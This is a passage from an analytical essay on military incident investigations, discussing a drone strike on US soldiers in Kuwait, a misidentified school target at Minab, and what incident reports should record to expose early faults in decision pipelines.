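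Better radar might well have saved lives, because even a short warning could have sent people back to the bunkers. It might not have stopped the drone, since the only nearby air defence was a Patriot battery more than ten miles away that was poorly suited to shooting down drones. Keeping the unit elsewhere would almost certainly have saved these six soldiers, though Iran might have hit another site. The effect of overhead cover is harder to judge. It is therefore true that the radar missed the drone, but this is one of at least two explanations that pass the test, along with the unit's location.

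The soldiers' complaints don't prove that the Army made a bad choice. If 20 sites had asked for counter-drone systems and the Army had only five, it would have told 15 sites that they were not a priority, and the public would have learned only about the one that Iran hit. The Army's ranking of the sites would be much better evidence, especially if it showed whether planners had considered the Iranian target list.

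The limits of the inquiry may explain why the Army drew so few lessons from the statements. An American official said in WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* that investigators had set out to establish the facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The Army recommended no discipline and praised the soldiers' courage. Unlike in Elish's examples, no operator took the blame, but attention still focused on the last thing that failed.

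### What an incident report must record

An incident report makes an early fault visible only if it covers the whole pipeline, from the original observation to the final action. At a minimum, investigators should record:

- each important input as it stood at the time, with its source, the date somebody last observed the fact, and any other records copied from it
- what each reviewer saw on the screen, including any warnings, and how long they had
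- the version of the software, the thresholds it used and the checks it did not perform
- every earlier warning, correction or request for resources, with the name of the office that received it and the reason for its response
- how the outcome would probably have changed if each element, or each plausible pair of elements, had been sound
- other cases that contain the same fault, including those in which somebody caught it

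Investigators need to collect some of this from messages and interviews, because the final paperwork will look tidy. According to Longreads, Baker draws on Lucy Suchman, whose *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) explains how formal procedures can obscure the work behind them. The target file listed the school as a military facility, with no record that an analyst had once noticed the change.

People may hide earlier warnings if they expect punishment for having ignored them. International aviation rules address this by having investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, while other authorities decide on blame. The Army could do the same, but it would then need a second inquiry into possible misconduct at Port Shuaiba. In December it was unclear whether the Army planned one.

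Military reports also have to keep some facts secret. The Army fully redacted more than 50 pages of its Port Shuaiba report. It could withhold radar data and still publish when each request for protection arrived, who refused it and why. For Minab, the Pentagon could publish how many first-day targets had records as old as the school's, and how many of those buildings had also changed use.
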